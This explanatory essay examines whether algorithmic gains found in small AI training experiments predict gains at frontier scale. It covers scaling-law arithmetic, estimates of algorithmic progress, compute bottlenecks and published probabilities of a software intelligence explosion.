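# Whether early algorithmic gains predict returns at larger scale in AI research

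## What an algorithmic gain is and how it can change with scale

An algorithmic gain is an improvement in method that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, the calculation used in training. AI models have improved partly through such gains and partly because developers have used more compute to train them. Researchers look for algorithmic gains mostly in small experiments, because the largest training runs cost too much to repeat for every idea. AI systems have begun to do this work too. In automated research, they propose a change to how a model learns, run the experiment and judge the result, with little human help and also mostly at small scale.

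People who study the pace of AI disagree about what small-scale results are worth. On the frontier view, a gain counts only once someone has proved it at or near frontier scale, the compute of the largest training runs of the day. On the early-signal view, small-scale results are enough, either because researchers can extrapolate from them or because they attract the money and compute for a larger test. Forecasts of how far AI could speed up its own development depend heavily on which view is right.

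Suppose an AI agent finds a change that trains a small language model 10% faster. In a model trained with 100,000 times the compute, the same change might also save 10%, or it might save 90%, or make the model worse. The small-model result is compatible with all three outcomes because of how a model's performance depends on compute.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A small experiment, with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, takes about 10^18 FLOPs. Training a model with 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens takes about 10^23. The largest current runs use around 10^26, according to Forethought's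 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026).

A program can run faster because it needs fewer operations (FLOPs) or because it does the same operations while leaving the chips idle less often. FlashAttention, a well-known rewrite of one step inside language models, reduces idle time without changing the FLOP count. In what follows, only a saving in operations counts as an algorithmic gain, so the agent's change here means 10% fewer FLOPs.

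The usual measure of performance is pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text; lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grow. A scaling law is a curve fitted to this relationship. Its simplest form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where C is compute and E is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, a·C^(−b), is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent b sets how fast it falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes, reducible loss against compute is a straight line with slope −b.

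For language models b is small. At b = 0.08, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 5%, and halving it takes nearly 6,000 times the compute. The line may not stay straight outside the range of the data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

### From a better loss to a compute multiplier

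A drop in loss of 0.03 means little to anyone outside the field, and points on one test do not convert into points on another. Measuring improvements in compute gives them a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation. Researchers train a model with compute C and measure its performance, then apply the improvement at the same C and measure again. They then estimate C′, the compute the unimproved method would need to match the better result. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

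Davidson and colleagues considered each gain only at the scale used in the original experiment, and noted that gains may interact with scale. Asking a model to reason step by step, for instance, tends to help bigger models more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore replaced the single number with a function, f(C), defined so that the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. If f(C) is 2, the new method needs half the compute. If it is 1, there is no gain, and if it is below 1, the new method is worse.

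The agent's 10% saving is a gain of 1/0.9, or about 1.11x. With an exponent near 0.1, this gain lowers the reducible loss by only about 1%, which already takes the agent some effort to distinguish from random variation between runs.

The agent also can't count on such gains multiplying when combined. Twenty independent gains of 1.1x would multiply to 6.7x, but real gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They used an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts components to see what they contribute. Multiplying the separate effects of four modern components gave an expected combined gain of 3.55x, but reverting all four together showed a gain of only 1.33x.

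### How a gain grows, shrinks or changes sign

Let the old method's reducible loss be a·C^(−b) and the new method's a′·C^(−b′). By the definition of f, the new method at compute C/f must have the same loss as the old one at C:

a′·(C/f)^(−b′) = a·C^(−b)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/b′) · C^(1 − b/b′)

Whether the gain changes with scale depends on the two exponents. If they are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant. The two lines on the logarithmic graph are then parallel, and the gain is scale-invariant, so a gain of 1.11x in a small model is also 1.11x in the largest. If the exponents differ, the gain is scale-dependent. When b′ is greater than b, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. When b′ is smaller, the gain shrinks and at some point becomes a loss.

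If b = 0.08 and b′ = 0.10, the power of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, about 1.6, and a 100,000-fold increase multiplies it by ten. The table shows two methods with these exponents that differ only in their starting point at 10^18 FLOPs.

| Compute of the old method (FLOPs) | Gain of a method that starts at 2x | Gain of a method that starts at 0.5x |
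|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.0x | 0.5x |
| 10^19 | 3.2x | 0.8x |
| 10^20 | 5.0x | 1.3x |
| 10^21 | 8.0x | 2.0x |
| 10^22 | 12.6x | 3.2x |
| 10^23 | 20x | 5.0x |

A method that halves the compute needed at 10^18 FLOPs cuts it by a factor of twenty at 10^23. The method in the right-hand column needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10^18, and at equal compute its reducible loss is about 7% higher. An agent that keeps whatever lowers the loss in small runs would discard it, even though it breaks even at about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs and needs a fifth of the old method's compute at 10^23.

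The same arithmetic applies to the agent's 1.11x gain. If the change leaves the exponent at 0.08, the gain is still 1.11x at 10^23. If it raises the exponent to 0.10, the gain is 11x. If it lowers the exponent to 0.075, the gain is about 0.5x, so the large model needs about twice as much compute as before. A gain as small as 1.11x is easily lost, since a fall in the exponent from 0.08 to about 0.0793 cancels it by 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues report 95% intervals of up to ±0.001 on their fitted exponents, so even careful small runs may not show whether a gain of this size survives at larger scale.

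Differences as large as the one in the table do occur. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before it. The Transformer's gain was 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29x at 2.5, and getting from the first loss to the second takes roughly 100 times more compute with an LSTM. But replacing the LSTM with the Transformer was an unusually large design change. Gundlach and colleagues also tested the modern Transformer without four components that were added later, and the exponent was nearly the same (0.089 without them, 0.093 with them), so for an ordinary tweak it is better to assume at first that the gain doesn't change with scale.

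A gain can also change less regularly than the formula implies, shrinking and then growing as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues had published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in favour of more data. The expression that Gundlach and colleagues derive for that correction gives a gain of about 2.6x at 10^16 FLOPs, almost none at 10^18 and about 7x at 10^23, so a single test near 10^18 would have found almost no gain.

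Sometimes f has no finite value. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image classifiers, including the 2012 network AlexNet. A later design, VGG-11, needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy AlexNet could reach, but its final accuracy was higher. Measured by compute-equivalent gain, VGG-11 was a step backwards up to AlexNet's maximum accuracy. Above that maximum, the gain can't be calculated because no amount of compute would bring AlexNet to the same accuracy.

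### Size, predictability and money

People arguing about small experiments often conflate three questions: whether a gain is the same size at all scales, whether its size at large scale can be predicted from small runs, and whether anyone will pay for the larger run.

The size of a gain at each scale is a property of the two methods being compared, but how well anyone can predict it depends on the available evidence. For example, the gain that grows from 2x to 20x is strongly scale-dependent, yet anyone who knows both exponents can predict its size at 10^23 exactly. Forethought notes that a researcher who knew a gain was scale-invariant would need to test it at only one scale, while a scale-dependent gain would need tests at many scales to trace out f(C). In practice, nobody knows beforehand which kind of gain they have found, so even a scale-invariant one takes several runs to establish.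 The size of the errors in such forecasts has to be measured empirically.

Evidence that gains depend on scale therefore does not establish the frontier view. If past gains grew with compute along straight lines, researchers could have estimated the slopes from small runs at several scales. The frontier view also requires that the lines bend or that small runs measure the slopes too poorly to extrapolate.

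A developer's decision to fund a larger run is poor evidence that a gain will transfer, meaning that it will hold at the larger scale, though the run will test whether it does. On a training run that costs $100 million, a dependable 10% saving is worth $10 million. A near-frontier experiment, which uses a fixed and sizeable fraction of the largest run's compute, costs about $1 million if the fraction is 1%. A developer may well pay that to test a change whose prospects are quite uncertain, since a small chance of an 11x gain is worth a great deal. The same developer may pass over a well-established gain because the chips are needed more for something else.

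### How fast methods have improved

The best-known measurements compare how much compute earlier and later methods need to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network, the halving time was 17 months. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold fall in three years.

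Even this direct experiment is sensitive to its baseline. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x instead of 44x.

The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law with an added term for publication year to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. In the paper's preferred version of the law, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend amounts to a gain of about 22,000x.

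The 22,000x figure has long been cited, but the paper it comes from calls it a naive extrapolation. No two models in the paper's data showed a gain of even 10,000x. The interval for the halving time is also wide. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190x, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million x. The paper's preferred statistical model holds the exponents constant and treats progress as a steady multiplier. Versions in which the exponents change over time fitted almost as well, so the data could not show whether the gains were scale-invariant. Researchers have since studied what the 22,000x consists of.

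Later estimates use other yardsticks:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability built from 38 benchmarks.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), traced the cheapest model to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025.
- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments instead, training small models on the typical methods and the typical public data of each year from 2019 to 2025.
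- The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collected the estimates available by February 2026 and added a best guess by Anson Ho, who had led two of the underlying studies.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x (Epoch AI's figure, on updated data) |
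| Ho, Denain and colleagues | about 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x, depending on the averaging | 2x to 200x (forecast for the next year) |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |
| Epoch AI, best guess | about 10x | 2x to 50x |

The error bars on the estimates that Epoch AI charted range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The uncertainty is partly due to a lack of data, since developers seldom publish their training compute, and partly statistical. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

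The estimates also measure different things. Most of them count better training data together with better algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments at 10^19 FLOPs, data accounted for a 12.0x gain over the six years and model recipes for 3.7x. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, the fall in the resources needed to match capabilities that somebody has already reached. It does not show how much the same methods add at the frontier. Because the estimates measure different things, two of them can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months and points out that one of them measures the cost of running models, not training them.

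If f(C) is not constant, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, and better data would not remove that ambiguity. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that gains do not change with scale because they had too little data to test any other assumption. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also treat algorithmic efficiency as a single quantity, the inverse of the compute needed for a given capability. They illustrate it with a 700-fold fall, from 2019 to 2026, in the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They note that a fuller account would allow for scale.

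Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of models that all use one modern design, a Transformer with mixture of experts (which uses only part of the network for each piece of text), while their compute grows at the historical pace. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not rise at all when measured against a plain Transformer, assuming that mixture of experts gives a constant 2x gain.

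## The case that gains must be proved at frontier scale

Developers have far more ideas for improving training than they can test on large models. If the gain from an idea can grow, shrink or change sign with compute, ideas ranked by their gains at 10^18 FLOPs may rank differently at 10^26. A developer who relied on the wrong ranking would reject ideas that would have helped and adopt others that do nothing or do harm in a very expensive run. Advocates of frontier-scale testing therefore argue that developers can learn which ideas to adopt only from tests close to the size of the planned run.

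Researchers report that small-scale experiments can make a method look either better or worse than it would be at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The usual example of a method that small experiments would undervalue is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. It would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, but became important at the scale of GPT-4. If a small model can't do a task at all, testing methods for that task on it may provide no evidence about how well they work.

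Automated research adds labour to this process through ideas, code and analysis, but it doesn't add chips. This matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress keeps accelerating without added hardware. A laboratory that sets aside as much compute for research as for its largest run can do 100 experiments at 1% of that run's size, whether a thousand people or a billion AI copies are proposing what to test.

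### What researchers at the laboratories expect

People who run these experiments mostly agree that compute would be the constraint, but they disagree about how tight it would be. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each imagined a company that replaces every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour grows 900-fold. The company gets extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments keeps growing at the usual pace.

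Most of the five interviewees said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so extra labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. They estimated that 900 times the labour would make overall progress only about 2 to 20 times as fast as today's. The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go if the AI staff ran them at smaller scale wherever possible.

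| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Speed-up of experiments from running them smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3x for 30 years' worth | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3x | more than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5x to 2x |
| 3 | 20x | 10x |
| 4 | 10x for 3 years' worth, about 3x for 10 years' worth | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3x for 3 years' worth, 5x to 10x for 10 years' worth | 15% to 20% |

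The answers in the right-hand column range from 5% to tenfold, so these researchers disagreed sharply about the question that divides the frontier view from the early-signal view. The one who expected least from small experiments also expected the slowest overall progress, and the one who put the gain at tenfold expected the fastest. Five people from Forethought's professional network can't establish a pattern, and they answered before reasoning models and capable research agents existed.

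One observation from the interviews supports the frontier view more than the estimates do. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, while large ones are limited mainly by compute, and teams usually find the bugs at small scale before they start a large run. Cheap AI labour would therefore speed up small experiments far more than large ones. If small experiments are uninformative, the extra labour would mainly speed up the least useful work. One interviewee suggested partly addressing this by looking for the smallest scale at which an effect still appears and testing there.

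A larger set of interviews had similar results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Interviewees mentioned compute as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The counts include only what people brought up, and 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, so the figures don't show how common these views are in the field.

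Two of the 25 participants said the difficulty is validation, because AI systems can produce any number of ideas but somebody has to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student in the study said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, and doubted that models would learn to spot the valuable ones when experts with decades of experience struggle to. This selection problem would ease if AI systems could judge ideas well without running them, and there is some evidence that they can. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Better forecasts reduce the number of tests needed by removing weak candidates, but they can't replace the final test unless the forecaster has learned from large-scale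 results, which are the results a laboratory has fewest of.

### A ceiling on what labour can do

Economists have a standard way to express the claim that extra researchers can't replace tests. Let K be the compute available for research and L the research labour, both set to 1 at today's level, and let Y be the pace of software progress relative to today's. The production function is

Y = [a·K^r + (1−a)·L^r]^(1/r)

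Here a is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much compute matters (unrelated to the a in the scaling law), and r sets how easily one input can substitute for the other. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute when r is positive, but not when r is negative.

If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, then for r below 0, L^r shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and the bracket falls to a. The pace of progress therefore approaches a finite ceiling of a^(1/r). With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 for r = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6, for r = −0.4. At r = 0 the formula becomes K^a·L^(1−a), which has no ceiling.

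| Research labour | Pace at r = 0 | Pace at r = −0.2 | Pace at r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.0x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x | 4.9x |
| 100,000x | 316x | 20x | 5.5x |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32x | 5.7x |

A tenfold increase in labour has much the same effect in all three columns, so early results from automated research can't be used to tell which column is right. The columns differ clearly only once labour has grown a hundredfold or more. The five researchers' estimates of 2x to 20x for 900 times the labour correspond to values of r between about −1 and −0.07. All of these values imply a ceiling, but its height ranges from 2x to about 20,000x.

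Researchers at Epoch AI had used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out. They based their value of r on a 2014 study of manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This elasticity measures how far firms shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. It equals 1/(1−r), so r is about −0.4. Tom Davidson examined the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reported that economic estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

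Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Most of them cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and estimates of r move closer to zero. AI staff might reorganise a laboratory in days. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers faster or cleverer. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

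These are good reasons to distrust a value of r taken from factories, but they don't show that r is zero or above. Davidson's own range is −0.2 to 0. He reaches it largely because, given what an army of AI researchers could do, he finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x fairly implausible. The first item on his list of what they could do is run experiments at smaller scale. Someone who holds the frontier view already doubts that this works, so the argument from plausible ceilings won't do much to persuade them.

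Even at r = 0, with no ceiling, scarce compute can stop progress from accelerating. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research effort, which measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates after full automation if the returns exceed 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. But that calculation assumes only labour has to grow. At r = 0, the returns must be multiplied by labour's weight in the formula. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and labour has one-third, the returns fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 and progress slows down. Davidson still judges the returns at r = 0 to be comfortably high enough for an explosion, so labour's weight matters nearly as much as r.

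Besides chips, the need to do some work in sequence could cap the pace. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the usual growth models let progress go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. In practice, a training run consists of steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more runs side by side, but they don't shorten each one indefinitely. If every test takes a month and depends on the result of the one before, a laboratory can complete only twelve rounds a year, however many researchers it has. The work also has to be divided and coordinated so that a million AI researchers don't all make the same discovery. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep pace with the growth in research effort, the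 standard result still holds. If they lag somewhat behind, an explosion comes more slowly, and if they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without causing an explosion. Hardly anyone has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth.

### Counting experiments instead of compute

In its simplest form, the ceiling argument fits the history of AI poorly. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold. If r were −0.4, laboratories would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Labour would also be so scarce relative to compute by now that extra chips would be nearly useless, yet laboratories badly want more.

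The frontier view has a natural reply, which is that raw compute was never the right input. What a laboratory needs is near-frontier experiments, and the compute required for each one grows with the largest training run. The number a laboratory can afford is

n = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x is the benefit from extrapolation. If a test at a thousandth of the largest run's size is good enough, x is 1,000. A laboratory that spends a third as much compute on research as on training can then run about 333 useful experiments. If it needs tests at 1%, it can run about 33. Replacing K with n in the production function leaves the algebra unchanged, and the history no longer contradicts it, because n has not grown by seven orders of magnitude. It may not have grown at all.

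Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly for both versions. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Headcounts came from a business database, and training compute from Epoch AI's records of published models. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

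Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. The version with raw compute compares research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, companies increased compute per employee more than proportionally. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1, so compute and labour are substitutes and labour could in principle make up for a shortage of chips.

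The version with near-frontier experiments adds training compute to the regression. A single near-frontier experiment became more expensive over the decade, because the largest runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If companies could easily use staff instead, they would have bought fewer experiments per employee. No such shift appears in the data, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

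| Data or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An explosion is possible with an elasticity above 1, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. A fixed number of human researchers would then eventually cause an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

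The figures for near-frontier experiments appear to support the frontier view strongly, partly because of how the data were constructed. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Research compute in their data is therefore training compute divided by three. When they add training compute to the regression, the same series appears on both sides of the equation and accounts for nearly all of the variation, leaving only changes in headcount to be explained. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments was constant.

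The same problem weakens their main reason for doubting the raw-compute version. They argue that if that version were correct, adding training compute should have left the estimate unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. A series that appears on both sides would probably shift the estimate whichever version was true. The raw-compute result isn't secure either. It falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. The compute figures also look much too low. They imply that OpenAI's research compute cost about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent about $1 billion on it in 2024. An undercount by a constant factor would not change the elasticity, but nobody knows whether the factor was constant.

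The result of the only direct estimate depends almost entirely on whether near-frontier experiments are the right thing to count, so it doesn't show that they are a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, reached much the same position in September 2026. They write that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments do.

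### Whether near-frontier experiments are scarce

Davidson's first reply to the frontier view is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labour and the number of experiments would therefore both increase during a software intelligence explosion, even with hardware fixed.

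Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This counters the raw-compute version of the argument but not the version that requires near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms also make the largest training run more powerful in the same proportion, so the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same. A laboratory can run more experiments than before on models as good as last year's, but only the same number on models close to this year's.

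A company with AI researchers could instead keep its target fixed, for example by aiming for a run of 10^25 FLOPs rather than 10^28. It would give up a factor of 1,000 in compute, but an experiment using 1% of the run's compute would take 10^23 FLOPs instead of 10^26. If software progress is between 3x and 10x a year, it takes three to six years to make up a factor of 1,000. If the smaller experiments let the company progress ten times as fast, it would recover the loss in four to eight months. The plan depends on there being enough improvements left to find at the lower scale. It looks weaker if the big gains of the past came from designs that helped because compute kept growing, as Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition suggests.

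Davidson next argues that the frontier view predicts a slowdown in algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were a bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

But the number of near-frontier experiments each laboratory can run may matter more than the world's total. A laboratory that spends half as much compute on experiments as on its largest run can do 500 experiments at 0.1% of that run's size, however large the run is. Each experiment costs $1,000 when the largest model costs $1 million, and $100,000 when it costs $100 million. The world's total falls as fewer laboratories can afford to work at the frontier, but those that remain may run as many near-frontier experiments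 as before. Laboratories also share less with one another than they used to, which makes each one's own count more relevant than the total.

Davidson's argument could still hold for individual companies. If laboratories have increased their largest runs faster than their total compute, then n has fallen inside each of them too, and progress has continued anyway. He suspects this happened but isn't confident. Settling it would require a record of how each laboratory divided its compute between research and training over the years. Whitfill and Wu had to use a constant in place of that record. For now, the history is evidence against a frontier view based on the world's total, but it provides little evidence about one based on each company's own count.

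Labour could also raise n by raising x. A laboratory that learns to extrapolate reliably from tests at 0.01% of the largest run instead of 1% can run 100 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, and point out that a fixed x, however large, has no effect on whether an explosion happens. If x kept rising as AI researchers got better at extrapolating, the ceiling would disappear, at least until the experiments became too small to be informative. Much of the dispute is therefore about how small an informative experiment can be. Henry Josephson, who had worked with Sanderson and others on a study of past breakthroughs, called it a key crux whether the benefits of the important algorithmic advances can be seen only with large amounts of compute.

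### If only frontier tests count, past progress should not carry over

On a strict frontier view, a gain counts only when someone has proved it within a factor of 10 or 100 of the scale at which developers will use it. The largest models a few years from now may use more than 100 times the compute of today's, so nothing researchers have proved so far would count for them. Yet developers still use the Transformer and mixture of experts, which researchers first tested at a tiny fraction of current compute.

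Defenders of the view can answer that their claim is about finding the next gain. Gains that have held up through several increases in scale accumulate, and developers don't have to rediscover them. Each further gain needs larger tests, much as physicists need larger accelerators but can still use the results from smaller ones. Economists already model research in a similar way, with each advance leaving fewer easy discoveries. Whitfill and Wu also allow for some decay in earlier gains, noting that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

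The answer keeps the frontier view defensible by making it a matter of degree. Once its defenders admit that a method tested at 10^22 FLOPs often still works at 10^26, they can no longer say that small tests are uninformative in principle. They need to say how quickly small tests become less informative as the gap in scale grows, and whether this happens faster for new ideas than for the successful ones people remember. People remember the Transformer more easily than the many designs that looked equally good in 2017 and later failed, so a list of successes makes transfer look more reliable than it was.

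### The slow company and the automated one

Another argument against a low ceiling rests on a comparison of three imaginary companies rather than on the history. The companies have the same total compute, about 10 million chip-years, but very different amounts of labour.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800, all of median ability | 4,000, of mixed ability | 200,000, as good as the world's best |
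| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company stands for a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience a calendar year as 50 years. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less in its week than the normal company does in its year, perhaps a tenth as much or less. The step from normal to automated is at least as large as the step from slow to normal. Unless extra labour happens to stop being useful at exactly the level companies have today, the automated company should be at least ten times as productive as the normal one. The argument's originator estimated that it would be about 20 times as productive.

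The slow company has 250 times less labour than the normal one, counting only time and headcount. In the production function with r = 0, cutting labour 250-fold slows progress 16-fold, and raising it 250-fold speeds progress up 16-fold. With r = −0.4, the cut slows progress 57-fold, but the increase speeds it up only 4.4-fold. Someone who believes in the ceiling therefore has to hold that the present lies close to the bend in the curve, where cutting labour would slow progress much more than adding labour would speed it up.

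The present balance between chips and staff is not a coincidence, because companies choose it. They buy chips and hire staff until neither is obviously in surplus, which would keep them near the bend as both inputs grow. Laboratories pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers complain of too few chips, which suggests that the companies are near it now. People at the slow company would have no such complaint, because most of their 500 million chips would stand idle. But companies can only hire more people, not people who think 50 times as fast, so their choices show little about what speed would be worth.

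The slow company would also fail for reasons unrelated to the value of labour. Large training runs take longer than a week, and its staff would be using methods developed for fewer chips and more people. A company that had always had plentiful chips and little time would have automated its searches and redesigned its training runs to finish in a day. It is very hard to guess how far that company would be behind the normal one, and the argument depends on that number. The argument shows that a low ceiling requires a sharp bend near the present, but it can't establish a figure of 10x or 20x for gains beyond the present.

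### How likely a software intelligence explosion is

Some published probabilities of an intelligence explosion don't account for this dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds an explosion, defined as a self-sustaining acceleration with compute and human labour fixed, in 49% of simulated cases. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but explicitly excludes the compute for their experiments, so the 49% is better read as the chance of an explosion if experiments are not the constraint.

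Davidson and Anson Ho both estimated the chance of very fast software progress, taking compute bottlenecks into account. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so software alone would have to provide at least a 100,000-fold gain. He puts the chance that this happens despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, expects automation to speed up AI progress but thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

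Ho and Davidson argue on opposite sides, but Ho's number falls inside Davidson's range and their thresholds are almost the same. The slower software improves now, the harder that threshold is to meet. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, five orders of magnitude in a year is five times the present pace, just below the ceiling of 5.7x that r = −0.4 implies. At the older estimate of 3x a year, it is more than ten times the present pace, which is well above that ceiling.

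## The case that early signals are enough

Davidson's estimate of a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion depends partly on laboratories learning from ever smaller experiments. This is the prediction version of the early-signal view, which holds that careful small experiments show how a method will perform at large scale, so a laboratory needs little large-scale testing. In the investment version, a modest early result only has to justify the next, larger test, and success in that test attracts more money and compute.

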